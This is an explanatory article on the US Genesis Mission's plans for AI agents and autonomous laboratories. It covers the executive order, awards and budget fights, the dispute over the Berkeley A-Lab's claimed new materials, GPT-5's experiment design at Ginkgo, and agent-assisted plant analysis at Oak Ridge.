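# AI agents and autonomous laboratories in the Genesis Mission

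## What the Genesis Mission plans to automate

The Genesis Mission is a United States government programme that aims to speed up scientific research with artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump created it on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The Department of Energy (DOE) leads the work, and its under secretary for science, Darío Gil, directs the mission. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, provides general leadership and coordinates the other participating federal agencies.

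DOE brings its national laboratories to the programme. It operates 17 of them, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). The laboratories house X-ray light sources, neutron sources, particle accelerators and, as of November 2025, the world's three fastest supercomputers. Outside scientists can apply to use many of these machines. Some laboratories also work on nuclear weapons for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that maintains the stockpile.

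The Department of Energy (2026) says the mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) gives the goal as doubling research and development output, which is a looser target because output can rise simply through more spending. Trump's order contains neither target. He wrote only that the mission would "dramatically accelerate scientific discovery", and set no measure for it.

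### Agents, robots and the closed loop

Suppose a chemist wants to make the hardest possible ceramic from a certain powder and can change only the oven temperature. A robot bakes one sample at 700 °C, one at 800 °C and one at 900 °C, and an instrument measures their hardness as 5, 8 and 6. A program fits a simple curve through the three points and finds that it peaks at about 810 °C. The robot bakes the next sample at 810 °C, and the instrument measures its hardness. The program then refits the curve to all four measurements and picks another temperature.

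This cycle is a closed loop because each result is used to choose the next experiment, without a person deciding each step. In an autonomous laboratory, also called a self-driving laboratory, robots carry out the experiments and software chooses the next ones. The chemist hardly needs this to adjust one oven dial, but four settings with ten possible values each make 10,000 recipes, and real materials problems often have more settings.

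An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that plans and carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as code, databases or instruments. The curve-fitting program is not an agent, because it chooses only one number and the chemist has settled everything else beforehand. An agent with the same goal might read earlier papers, pick the powders, write the robot's instructions and, after a few soft samples, conclude that temperature was the wrong thing to vary. An agent might also work entirely on a computer, without running any physical experiments.

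A laboratory has a human in the loop if a person must approve a step, or can change it, before the system continues, as when the oven waits for the chemist to approve 810 °C. The laboratory can also keep a provenance record of the powder, measurements and program version that led to that temperature, so that someone else can check the result later.

### What the order requires

In section 3 of the order, Trump directed the secretary of energy, Chris Wright, to build the American Science and Security Platform (the Platform), a shared system of computers, data, models, agents and experimental tools. Section 3(a)(ii) calls for AI agents that explore design spaces, evaluate experimental outcomes and automate workflows. A design space is the full set of options, such as every recipe the ceramics laboratory could try. Section 3(a)(vi) calls for tools for "autonomous and AI-augmented experimentation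 and manufacturing". Neither clause specifies how much of an experiment a machine should run.

DOE delivers the Platform's capabilities to research projects through a cloud service, the American Science Cloud. In briefing slides for grant applicants, DOE places a framework for agents at the centre of that service, with software to divide work among agents and to monitor and control them. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), Gil told a House committee that DOE had already built some workflows in which supercomputers autonomously conduct experiments and iterate on the results.

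The order gave Wright until 22 July 2026, 240 days after the signing, to review which national laboratories and other federal research sites had robotic laboratories or production facilities capable of AI-directed work, and what technical and operational standards they needed (section 3(e)). DOE does not appear to have published that review, which would be the closest thing to an official inventory of the government's autonomous laboratories and what they can do.

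The next deadline, 21 August 2026, was for the Platform itself. Section 3(f) required Wright to "seek to demonstrate" an initial operating capability for at least one of the mission's official research problems, if money allowed. Two events could count towards this. In June NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, a proof-of-concept flight test vehicle that it had developed with AI, high-performance computing and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), and called it the first tangible demonstration of the Platform. Then on 22 July DOE showed the Platform at a summit in Washington. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reports that the audience saw a pre-recorded video, which disappointed some of them. It describes a single sign-on for all partner institutions, access to leading AI models, simulation agents, laboratory datasets and ways for users to connect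 their own tools, but does not mention a robot running an experiment. DOE does not appear to have declared publicly that the Platform reached its initial operating capability, so whether it met the deadline depends on how generously one interprets the two demonstrations.

Section 5(c)(ii), which sets no deadline, requires Wright to set clear policies on who owns, licenses and sells inventions made under the mission, including those "arising from AI-directed experiments". A company may supply the model, a national laboratory the robots and a university the original question, while software picks the successful recipe. Each partner will want to know its share before it joins. One team in the mission's Transformational AI Models Consortium, a group of laboratory teams that develops models for the Platform, is drafting intellectual-property language for agreements between laboratories and industry.

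Section 6 of the order requires Wright to report to the president every year, with the first report due on 24 November 2026. Each report must cover the Platform's status, the links between laboratories, user training, partnerships and research outcomes, including "measurable scientific advances". The order does not require Wright to publish the reports, to report on autonomous laboratories separately or to measure productivity, which DOE has promised to double.

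### The autonomous-laboratories challenge

The order also required a list of at least 20 research problems of national importance. In February 2026, the Department of Energy published 26 in *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, including "Achieving AI-Driven Autonomous Laboratories". The department argues that human-driven experiments slow the cycle of hypothesis, test and discovery and leave expensive national facilities poorly used. It proposes combining robotics, real-time analysis, hypothesis generation and "edge AI" (models that run on computers close to the instrument), so that decisions need not wait for a distant data centre.

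DOE proposes to automate "at least some parts" of the experimental process, and expects this to produce more data for training AI models and make experiments easier to repeat. Neither benefit requires a machine that makes discoveries by itself. The entry includes no numerical target, although others in the same list do. For nuclear power, DOE wants schedules at least twice as fast and operating costs more than 50% lower, and for the electricity grid, it wants decisions 20 to 100 times faster.

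Kratsios's office announced a broader version in July 2026. The Department of Health and Human Services, the National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology joined DOE on the challenge, and the goal became self-driving experimentation "at unprecedented scale" in laboratories that scientists can run and replicate from anywhere in the country. With remote access, a chemist at a small college could send a recipe to a robot in another state, and a second group could rerun the same instructions to check the result. The July version omits the phrase "at least some parts", but it is a single sentence in a press release, and DOE's web page on the challenge, *Achieving AI-Driven Autonomous Laboratories*, carries the February text.

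Officials and advisers have described different degrees of automation. In its slides for applicants, DOE described self-driving laboratories that automate the entire workflow, from forming a hypothesis to making the discovery. An advisory subcommittee was more cautious. Its report, *A Genesis Mission Roadmap for AI-Accelerated National Breakthroughs* (Garimella, Kohli and colleagues, 2026), describes "semi-autonomous laboratories" and states that AI will not remove the need for experiments, facilities or human creativity. The report's five-year plan for American-made permanent magnets aims for 75% autonomy in routine experimental cycles and a tenfold cut in the number of experiments. The autonomy target leaves out unusual experiments, where a scientist's judgement presumably matters most.

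DOE's list includes a bolder plan under its heading on materials for nuclear weapons. NNSA wants AI agents to "invent and test new plutonium purification methods" and pass only the best options to scientists for review, which would cut development from months to days. Scientists make the final decision here, whereas the entry on autonomous laboratories includes no approval step. The entries on designing and operating reactors and on responding to nuclear emergencies also call for human involvement or approval, so DOE seems to have included people where a mistake could be most dangerous. But scientists who review only the best options won't see whether the agents discarded a good method early or tested a hazardous one, unless they also get a record of the earlier steps.

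The label "autonomous laboratory" covers different kinds of projects. DOE's web page lists two national-laboratory projects under the challenge. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, scientists study the limits of microbial growth by connecting laboratory automation to BacterAI, a program that learns by trial and error and issues new experiments in minutes instead of days. This is a closed loop like the one in the oven example. The other project, at Argonne National Laboratory, uses AI models and agents to simulate fuel combustion and design engines, and DOE's description doesn't mention robots. DOE laboratories had built autonomous laboratories before the mission began, including the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which makes new inorganic materials.

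### The awards

DOE funded the Platform first, announcing $320 million in December 2025 for projects to begin building it, according to AIP. It then opened a $293 million competition for teams that would work on the challenges. Phase I awards pay a small team $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months to build a research workflow that uses AI and measure whether the AI gives any advantage. Phase II awards pay larger teams $6 million to $15 million over three years. The competition excluded the security challenges, which NNSA handles separately, so these figures don't cover the plutonium agents.

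In July 2026 DOE selected 278 projects, of which universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations 4, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). DOE said that selection only opens negotiations and does not commit the department to pay. Most of the projects are small Phase I efforts, and FedScoop put the total allocated by then at $250 million. In October DOE announced 12 more Phase II awards worth $159 million and six more in Phase I, for a first-year total of 297 projects. The July and October sums together exceed the $293 million on offer, so either they overlap or DOE added funding.

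The Department of Energy's October announcement, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI, which can mislead because the research literature usually reserves the term for a system far more capable than any human. Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to call AI "Super Intelligence", or SI. The government's term covers all AI, including a program that predicts the shape of a molecule. When DOE calls the Platform an "SI-driven discovery system" in *The Genesis Mission Platform*, it means that the Platform runs on AI.

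DOE's July announcement does not break down the 297 projects by challenge, so it is unclear how many concern autonomous laboratories. Such a breakdown would not give a full count, because projects under other challenges also automate experiments. One of the October awards, led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, is for a shared system that would design and run particle accelerators autonomously. The start-up Lila's *Powering American Science* describes a Genesis project with Caltech and the Berkeley laboratory to build a closed loop that searches more than 10 billion combinations of gases, electrolytes and operating conditions for ways to turn waste carbon into useful chemicals.

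One project that clearly belongs to the challenge is at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Engineers usually have to program each robot and instrument by hand, which is tedious and expensive, and a routine written for one laboratory may not work in another with different equipment. The university's *Connecting Autonomous Laboratories to Speed Scientific Advancement* describes a plan for AI agents to write these instructions, test them on a digital twin (a virtual copy of the laboratory), and correct what fails before sending them to the real machines. Herman Herman, who directs the university's National Robotics Engineering Center, leads the team, in partnership with researchers at Argonne and Lawrence Livermore national laboratories.

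In the first phase, the team will have agents generate instructions for increasingly complex tasks at Carnegie Mellon's automated laboratory and will run tests at the two national laboratories. Success would show that agents can operate unfamiliar equipment, but not yet that they can choose experiments worth doing. The results will depend heavily on the digital twins, because an agent can correct in simulation only the faults that the simulation includes, and it may omit problems such as a clogged pipette or a powder that clumps in damp air. After about six months, DOE decides whether a Phase I team may compete for the larger awards.

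### Other money, and Congress

In July the White House announced the largest figure attached to the mission, more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 federal agencies. The commitments take the form of research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and facilities. The White House published no breakdown with the announcement, so it is unclear how much of the total is new or how much will go to autonomous laboratories.

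Companies and other partners had promised more than $800 million by the same month. DOE's list of these commitments includes direct funding, but much of the total is in other forms, such as computing credits, access to AI models, cloud services and expertise. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that industry's commitments had reached $2.5 billion by late November.

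According to the think tank IFP, DOE's own spending comes mostly from its ordinary budget and partly from the 2025 tax and spending law, which gave DOE $150 million for civilian AI-for-science work and NNSA $115 million. For fiscal year 2027, the White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new DOE Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would support the mission. Little of this would have been additional money for science, because the request moved the $1.2 billion out of DOE's Office of Science, the department's main funder of basic research. The combined budget for Gil's offices would have grown by $116 million.

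Both chambers rejected the new office. The House bill gave it no funding and gave the Office of Science $8.53 billion, $1.39 billion more than the White House had requested. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its draft on 12 November, which capped Genesis-related work across three DOE offices at about $467.8 million. Gil told Wilkinson that funding limits the mission "at the scale of the impact we ought to be having". In late November, Congress had still not passed a final bill, and DOE and its laboratories were operating at the previous year's funding levels under a stopgap law that expires at midnight on 11 December 2026.

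## The A-Lab at Berkeley and the dispute over its new materials

The A-Lab is the best-documented autonomous laboratory that predates the Genesis Mission. Gerbrand Ceder, a materials scientist, runs it for the University of California, Berkeley and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and DOE paid for most of its early work. The lab makes inorganic powders, such as the oxides and phosphates that battery researchers study. Ceder's group described the lab's first large campaign, which ran for 17 days, in *Nature* in November 2023. Other chemists soon disputed what the lab had made and whether any of it was new, and the group corrected the paper in January 2026.

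### From a computed prediction to a powder

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, began by selecting compounds to make from the Materials Project, a database of crystal structures and their computed energies. They kept compounds that were absent from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, the main database of measured crystals, and whose computed energy was low enough that they should not break down. They excluded radioactive, toxic and very rare elements, as well as any composition that appeared in a standard handbook or in recipes that software had extracted from more than 24,000 papers. That left 432 candidates, of which 146 should survive in air, and the researchers chose targets whose starting powders were easy to obtain.

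One of these targets was CaFe₂P₂O₉, a calcium iron phosphate. A model trained on 33,343 published procedures selected starting powders based on those used for similar known compounds, much as a chemist might. A second model predicted the furnace temperature. The software produced four recipes for CaFe₂P₂O₉, each combining a source of calcium, an iron oxide and an ammonium phosphate at 1,100 °C.

A machine weighed the powders into a vial, and a mixer spun them with ethanol and ceramic balls to make a slurry. An automated pipette moved the slurry to a small crucible. After the slurry dried, a robot arm loaded the crucible into one of four furnaces, which held it at the chosen temperature for four hours. Another arm took the cooled sample to a shaker, which ground it to powder, and then to an X-ray instrument.

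X-ray diffraction helps identify a crystal from the pattern of peaks produced when its regularly spaced atoms scatter X-rays strongly at particular angles. The A-Lab's scan took eight minutes. Then 100 neural networks voted on which crystals the powder contained. For the targets, the researchers trained the networks on patterns simulated from computed structures rather than on measured patterns. Another program checked the vote by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a proposed crystal structure until its calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. The program also estimated how much of each crystal the sample contained. If the target made up more than half of the sample, the laboratory stopped working on that target.

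All four CaFe₂P₂O₉ recipes failed, producing glassy samples that had probably melted. The ARROWS3 algorithm then directed the robots to repeat them at 800 °C to find out what formed along the way. Szymanski and colleagues report in their supplement that every mixture turned into the same two compounds, calcium phosphate and iron phosphate. According to the computed energies, the reaction stopped there because combining those two into the target would release only 8 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom, which is very little to drive a reaction between solids.

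ARROWS3 therefore selected two mixtures for which it did not predict both compounds. One followed the same path as before. The other, which combined calcium oxide with a different pairing of iron oxide and phosphate, formed a new intermediate at 900 °C. This intermediate's reaction with the remaining calcium oxide would release 77 meV per atom, and at 1,000 °C the mixture yielded a powder that was 75% CaFe₂P₂O₉.

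The algorithm assumes that solids usually react two at a time. The A-Lab keeps a database of the pairwise reactions it has observed, so it can skip a recipe if earlier experiments already show what it will produce. Szymanski and colleagues found that this can shrink the set of possible experiments by up to 80%.

The A-Lab paper, first published as *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets, a success rate of 71%.

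### The critique

Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University raised objections shortly after publication. In March 2024, they and five colleagues published *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed every claimed product. They were impressed that robots had taken over the laborious steps and that software had proposed reasonable recipes, but they concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials.

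Their review covered 43 products, because Ceder's group had obtained two more by reworking failed samples by hand. The group had classed 36 of the 43 as full successes and the rest as partial ones. In half of the 36, Leeman and colleagues found very poor matches between the proposed structure and the measured pattern, often with strong peaks left unexplained. An automated program that relies on a single score for the overall match can miss how serious this is. An unexplained peak may mean the sample contains a different material altogether, but a slightly misshapen peak can lower the score just as much.

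Disorder was a more common problem, affecting 24 of the 36. In an ordered crystal each element has its own positions, while in a disordered one two or more elements share positions at random. The Materials Project lists only ordered structures, because standard quantum calculations cannot easily represent a position that is half magnesium and half nickel. It can therefore list an ordered compound as undiscovered when chemists have known the disordered version for years.

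MgTi₂NiO₆ shows why ordered and disordered versions of a compound are hard to tell apart. The Materials Project predicted a crystal with magnesium and nickel in separate positions. Chemists had already reported a compound with the same proportions of each element but with magnesium and nickel mixed at random. Both versions produce diffraction peaks at the same angles, with only slight differences in height. Leeman and colleagues found that the known compound, with 2% nickel oxide as an impurity, explained the A-Lab's pattern adequately, so the pattern does not establish that the lab made a new material. They accepted that very careful measurement of the peak heights might still reveal the ordered version, but Ceder's group had not made that comparison.

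For some other targets, diffraction could easily distinguish the ordered and disordered versions. An ordered zinc nickel antimony oxide should have a strong peak at 17.9°, and the A-Lab's sample did not. For a magnesium copper vanadium oxide, the distinguishing peak is at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10°. Five more products were probably disordered lead antimony oxides, related to the pigment Naples yellow, that chemists had described in the 1980s.

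Leeman and colleagues were willing to accept three products, 5% of the 58 targets, as correctly made. CaFe₂P₂O₉ was the only one of the 43 in which they found no significant problem. But other researchers reported all three between 2021 and 2023, too late for the database snapshot used to make the predictions. Mineralogists described CaFe₂P₂O₉ as a natural mineral after Ceder's group submitted its paper.

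The critique by Leeman and colleagues also has limits. They worked from digitised images of the published graphs, which are less precise than the original measurements, and did not claim their own fits were definitive. For many of the phosphates, they suggested known materials that might explain the pattern but did not carry out a full refinement. Their work shows that the original evidence was inadequate, but does not establish what each of the 43 samples contained.

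### The reply and the correction

According to Leeman and colleagues, Ceder's group conceded early on that the A-Lab did not meet human standards. The group argued that the laboratory could still show quickly that a substance can be made, and that chemists could then improve the synthesis and study the material properly. It also explained that the compounds were new to the A-Lab. Leeman and colleagues rejected the first argument because the diffraction patterns did not show that most of the targets had formed. They considered the second at odds with a paper that had "novel materials" in its title.

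On 19 January 2026, *Nature* published an *Author Correction* in which Szymanski and colleagues acknowledged that readers could misinterpret their claims of novelty. They had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials". They had also refined the diffraction patterns again by hand, and reviewers checked this work. The new refinements confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and left four inconclusive, because known materials could produce similar patterns. They removed one further compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, which they had mistakenly included in the training data.

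The corrected result is 36 compounds from 57 targets, or 63%. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) uses these figures, but the copy of the *Nature* paper in the PubMed Central archive still gives the original 41 of 58 in a summary line. In the corrected paper, recipes based on the literature produced 30 of the 36 compounds before any learning from failures. The closed loop, which used feedback from failed attempts, improved the yield of nine targets, including six that the first recipes had not produced.

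The two sides still disagreed on the count after the correction. Szymanski and colleagues count a sample as a success if it has the target's composition and basic structure, even if some elements have swapped places. By that rule, a sample of the long-known disordered MgTi₂NiO₆ would count. The rule is reasonable for testing whether a robot can make a given composition, but it is a poor test of the prediction. Disorder can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties, and someone may have wanted the material for its predicted structure.

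Other prediction systems have the same difficulty. *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* (Juelsholt, 2025) describes MatterGen, a Microsoft model that proposes new materials. Its developers presented the compound TaCr₂O₆ as a proof of concept, but the synthesis produced a disordered version. A faster laboratory would not have prevented this, because the error begins with the list of targets.

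### The laboratory today

The A-Lab now has a custom AI agent that interprets results and proposes the next round of experiments, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* People still set the direction of the research, decide what to test and improve the machines. If a rack jams or a powder runs out at night, the robots stop and the system sends a graduate student an email and a Slack message. The student can log in from bed, check the lab's cameras and try to fix the problem.

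Scientific American puts the A-Lab's pace at roughly 100 times that of a human researcher, but does not explain the comparison. The A-Lab group reports 353 experiments in the 17-day campaign, or about 21 a day. It also reports processing 2,455 samples with the same workflow over a year and a half, an average of four or five a day, which is much slower than the campaign. About 3.9% of operations over that longer period had a fault, usually a mechanical one such as a robot arm failing to pick something up.

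Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee have built a similar system, the Autonomous Chemistry Laboratory. Its robots mill powders, move them in and out of crucibles and heat them to make compounds such as LLZO, a ceramic that conducts lithium ions. The system is connected to an X-ray diffractometer. *Fantastic Scientific Agents and How to Build Them* (2026) proposes using an AI agent there to carry out Rietveld refinement, the step that caused much of the trouble at Berkeley, and return the results immediately to guide the next synthesis.

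### Checking results at machine speed

The dispute over the A-Lab concerned whether it had correctly identified the materials it made and whether they were new. Adding robots improves a lab's ability to run experiments, but not its ability to make either judgment. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani et al., 2026), a report published by Oak Ridge, cites the A-Lab correction as part of its evidence that researchers can now generate candidate discoveries faster than they can verify them.

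Ceder's group has since changed how it identifies products. Its newer software, Dara, ranks several possible explanations for each diffraction pattern. *Dara* (2025), which introduced the software, cites the critique by Leeman and colleagues. The A-Lab used Dara for a dataset that Walters, McDermott and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Precursor Genome*. The robots tried every possible pair of 46 common starting powders, 1,035 reactions in all. The dataset includes the pairs that failed to react, which chemists rarely publish and which a model needs to predict failures. The paper does not claim any discoveries of new materials.

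The checking took a great deal of human work. Two experts independently scored the analysis of each of the 1,351 scans, and a third decided if they disagreed, which meant at least 2,702 judgements. Where the software had chosen wrongly, a person redid the refinement by hand. At eight minutes each, the scans would take one instrument about seven and a half days of continuous running. If human checking remains the slowest step, as Leeman and colleagues warned, a robotic laboratory may end up no faster than an ordinary one.

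The timing of the checks also matters. In the 2023 campaign, the researchers did their full manual re-analysis after the robots had finished. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes a similar sequence, in which researchers making lithium compounds used Dara during the campaign and inspected all the patterns by hand afterwards. A late check can correct the published result, but by then the software may already have chosen further experiments based on a wrong identification.

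Better software can't recover information that the measurement never captured, as with the vanadium compound's missing peak. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* calls for independent measurements by other methods when diffraction is ambiguous. Leeman and colleagues recommend measuring the chemical composition of every claimed new material, and Szymanski and colleagues suggest adding electron microscopy and mass spectrometry to future laboratories. But composition alone would not have shown whether MgTi₂NiO₆ was ordered or disordered, because both versions contain the same elements in the same proportions.

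Judging whether a material is new requires checking the literature as well as the sample. The A-Lab's screening excluded compositions found in its collection of recipes and in the handbook, but still let through many targets that chemists had already reported in the same or a closely related form. The corrected supplement lists these earlier reports, some of them from the 1980s. Finding them required no new experiment. If the group had searched for them before the campaign, it could have dropped those targets or changed its claims about them.

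## What AI agents have done in biology, chemistry and computation

In the A-Lab's 2023 campaign, software chose recipes for compounds that people had already selected. Several newer systems use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to make other decisions, such as which metal to recover from a waste stream or what caused a sudden change in a measurement. These systems differ widely in how much they decide, and official descriptions do not always make this clear.

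### The Ginkgo system at Pacific Northwest

On 4 December 2025, ten days after Trump signed the Genesis Mission order, Chris Wright opened the Anaerobic Microbial Phenotyping Platform (AMP2), an automated biology laboratory at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in Richland, Washington. Scientists will use it to study microbes that live without oxygen, some of which could make fuels, chemicals and materials. A microbe's phenotype is the set of traits it displays. According to Rickey, in *Department of Energy, PNNL Partner to Power the Nation's Bioeconomy*, the traits of interest include how fast a microbe grows, which nutrients and temperatures suit it, and how long it keeps producing a useful compound.

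Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company, built AMP2. AMP2's oxygen-free enclosure holds 14 robots and 18 instruments, according to the trade outlet SynBioBeta. Robotic arms move samples along a track between the instruments.

PNNL (2026) reports that the AMP2 contract was worth $4.6 million and dates from 2024, before the Genesis Mission existed. The day after AMP2 opened, Ginkgo Bioworks (2025) announced a separate four-year contract worth up to $47 million for a larger laboratory, the Microbial Molecular Phenotyping Capability, which it has yet to build. Scientific American mistakenly gave the $47 million figure for AMP2. AMP2 is a prototype for the larger laboratory, which will have more than 100 instruments and 32,000 square feet of space, compared with AMP2's 1,800. PNNL expects to open it by 2030.

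PNNL plans for AI agents to analyse AMP2's results as they arrive and redirect the next experiments, either automatically or together with scientists. Automation engineers will run and maintain the equipment. AMP2 began operating in January 2026, but PNNL's announcements report no experiments chosen by an agent.

### GPT-5 and the protein reactions

Ginkgo has already let GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in August 2025, choose experiments at Ginkgo's own laboratory in Boston. The goal was to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. This technique makes proteins outside living cells. Technicians break open bacteria to obtain lysate, a liquid that contains the cells' protein-making machinery. They then add DNA that encodes the protein they want, along with salts, sugars, amino acids and other reagents.

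In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues asked GPT-5 to minimise the cost per gram of a green fluorescent protein, which is easy to measure because it glows. The model designed plates with 384 small wells, each plate holding 78 different mixtures in four copies, plus controls. A validation program rejected designs that used unavailable reagents or impossible volumes. Ginkgo's software turned the remaining designs into instructions for the robots, which mixed the reactions, incubated them and measured their glow. GPT-5 then received the data, wrote a notebook entry interpreting them and designed the next plates.

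The team completed six rounds in six months. GPT-5 designed the first round without any experimental data. The six rounds covered 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates. The widely reported figure of 36,000 is the total for the whole project, which used 580 plates. Both figures count distinct mixtures, so there were more individual reactions. The project produced almost 150,000 data points.

The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the baseline of $698 a gram. The baseline was a recipe that Olsen and colleagues published in August 2025, which cost $1,676 a litre and yielded 2.4 grams of protein per litre. The new mixture yielded 3.04 grams per litre, which implies a cost of about $1,283 a litre. The saving therefore came from both a 23% cheaper mixture and a 27% higher yield.

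It is unclear how much of this saving came from GPT-5. Lysate and DNA make up more than 90% of the cost of Olsen's recipe, and Ginkgo's standard protocol used lower doses of both. After the third round, Ginkgo's staff also improved the lysate and changed the DNA design. In the fourth round, the team gave GPT-5 web access, data-analysis tools and Olsen's paper. Performance jumped in that round, but all these changes had been made at once. Running Olsen's recipe with Ginkgo's new lysate and DNA would have helped to separate their effects, but Smith and colleagues compared their results with Olsen's published figures. They also did not report how an ordinary optimisation program would have done with the same number of plates.

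GPT-5's contribution is easier to see in the other reagents, whose cost fell from $60 to $26 per gram of protein. Before the model had access to Olsen's paper, it suggested adding ribose, potassium phosphate and cheaper forms of the building blocks of RNA, all of which were important to Olsen's recipe. Its choice of reagents probably raised the yield too, which would have lowered the cost of the lysate and DNA per gram.

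People did most of the practical work. Ginkgo's staff wrote the robot protocols, prepared and loaded the reagents, and bought new ones that GPT-5 suggested. After GPT-5 noted in its early notebook entries that supposedly identical reactions varied by more than 40%, staff reformulated several stock solutions, and the typical variation fell to 17%.

Staff also tested the winning mixture by hand in 2-millilitre tubes, and the 40% saving comes from those tests. Reactions in tubes usually yield more, probably because they get more oxygen. In the robots' 384-well plates, the same mixture produced only 0.29 grams per litre, compared with about 0.25 for Olsen's recipe. A different mixture, which cost $430 a gram in tubes, produced 0.72 grams per litre in the plates, but its results varied widely. That mixture may be more useful to an automated laboratory than the one with the record-low price.

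Smith and colleagues found serious design errors in only two of the 480 plates. In one, GPT-5 converted units incorrectly and filled the wells with reactions missing most of their ingredients. But the team had asked for twice as many designs as it needed because some would fail validation, so the low error rate reflects the validation program as well as the model.

The result may not carry over to other proteins. When the team tried one of its best mixtures on 12 others, only six reached levels visible in a standard gel test. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges this limit, says the work still required human oversight, and mentions possible implications for biosecurity. Everyone who wrote the preprint is a current or former employee of OpenAI or Ginkgo, which funded the work.

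### Plant images at Oak Ridge

The Orchestrated Platform for Autonomous Laboratories (OPAL) is a DOE project to build a network of automated biology laboratories. It includes AMP2 and a plant-imaging greenhouse at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. At the greenhouse, people design the experiments and an AI agent helps interpret them. *Exploring the Genesis Platform Capabilities to Accelerate Scientific Discovery in OPAL* (Rosendo, Souza and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent works and reports on a 40-day trial.

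In the greenhouse, a conveyor carries up to 520 trays of plants along a 700-foot track past five imaging stations, day and night. Every hour, a server prepares the new images and sends them to Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge. An image-recognition model on Frontier outlines the plants in each image, and other software uses the outlines to calculate traits such as leaf area. The results go into a shared data store.

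Biologists type their questions to an agent called the Co-Scientist. If the data are already stored, the agent writes and runs code to analyse them, checks that the plant names are real, and returns the answer with the code. This takes three to ten seconds. If the question needs a new analysis, the agent asks for details until it has a complete plan, then asks the biologist to confirm it before the system uses expensive computing time. A second agent on the Frontier supercomputer carries out the plan, processing only the images that still need it. Analysing eight plants takes about five minutes, or up to two hours when the supercomputer is busy. The biologist must still judge whether the answer makes biological sense.

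OPAL uses five services of the American Science Cloud. They host the Co-Scientist, give it access to language models, store versions of the image-recognition model, hold the shared data and keep provenance records. The data and provenance services are not yet fully integrated into the Platform. OPAL uses existing tools from outside the cloud to move images and to pass messages between the two agents.

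The provenance software, Flowcept, records the questions, the language model's responses, the code and the computing jobs. A biologist can ask for a "provenance card" that lists which plants and images an analysis used, which version of the image model processed them and which computer ran the analysis. Rosendo and colleagues found that keeping these records added less than 1% to the running time.

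The trial tested how 360 pennycress plants responded to nickel in their soil. In the earlier workflow, a scientist spent about two hours a day for six days analysing images from such a trial, and got a limited set of traits after it had ended. The new system produces the full set within minutes of each round of imaging. Rosendo and colleagues estimate that the analysis is about 600 times faster, which would reduce 12 hours to a little over a minute, though the plants still needed 40 days to grow.

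Faster analysis was most useful on 3 May 2026, when the Co-Scientist helped to find a watering fault. A biologist asked it for plants whose leaf area had dropped by more than 30% between measurements that day. It found five and suggested that watering had failed. Technicians watered them, and by the next morning four had recovered and the fifth was still declining. With the old workflow, nobody would have seen the drop in the data until the trial was over.

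The Co-Scientist's interpretation was less reliable in another of the sample exchanges, which Rosendo and colleagues describe as representative rather than verbatim. When asked for the five plants with the largest leaves, the agent concluded that the top one showed "strong tolerance to moderate Ni levels" because its leaf area was "well above the control plants". The plant measured 110.23 square millimetres, and the two untreated plants in the same table measured 108.26 and 107.22. A difference of 2 or 3% between single plants is almost no evidence of tolerance. To judge tolerance, the agent would have needed to compare several plants of the same genetic type with and without nickel. It suggested that type as a candidate for breeding without making this comparison.

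Biologists can ask the language model to check a report against its provenance card, but Rosendo and colleagues warn that a model reviewing its own output has blind spots. The card would also help little with the nickel answer, because the measurements may be correct even though the conclusion does not follow from them.

The biologists in the trial expect the system to at least double their productivity on projects where analysis is the bottleneck. This matches the mission's overall goal, but it is their projection, not a measured result.

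### Recovering metals with SciLink

PNNL's SciLink makes more of the scientific decisions than the Co-Scientist does. *Operationalizing Serendipity* (2025) introduced it as a set of agents that analyse materials data, judge how new a finding is and plan the next experiment. Ritchhart, Allec and colleagues (2026) then used it in *Agentic workflow enables the recovery of critical materials from complex feedstocks* to separate valuable metals from the salty water of Oklahoma oil and gas wells and from two kinds of permanent magnet, each dissolved in acid.

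For each liquid, the agent received a list of the elements present and chose which to recover, based on their value and concentration. It then proposed a way to make the chosen metal form a solid while the others stayed dissolved, and designed 96 small experiments to test the idea. A robot mixed the chemicals, and an instrument measured what the solids contained.

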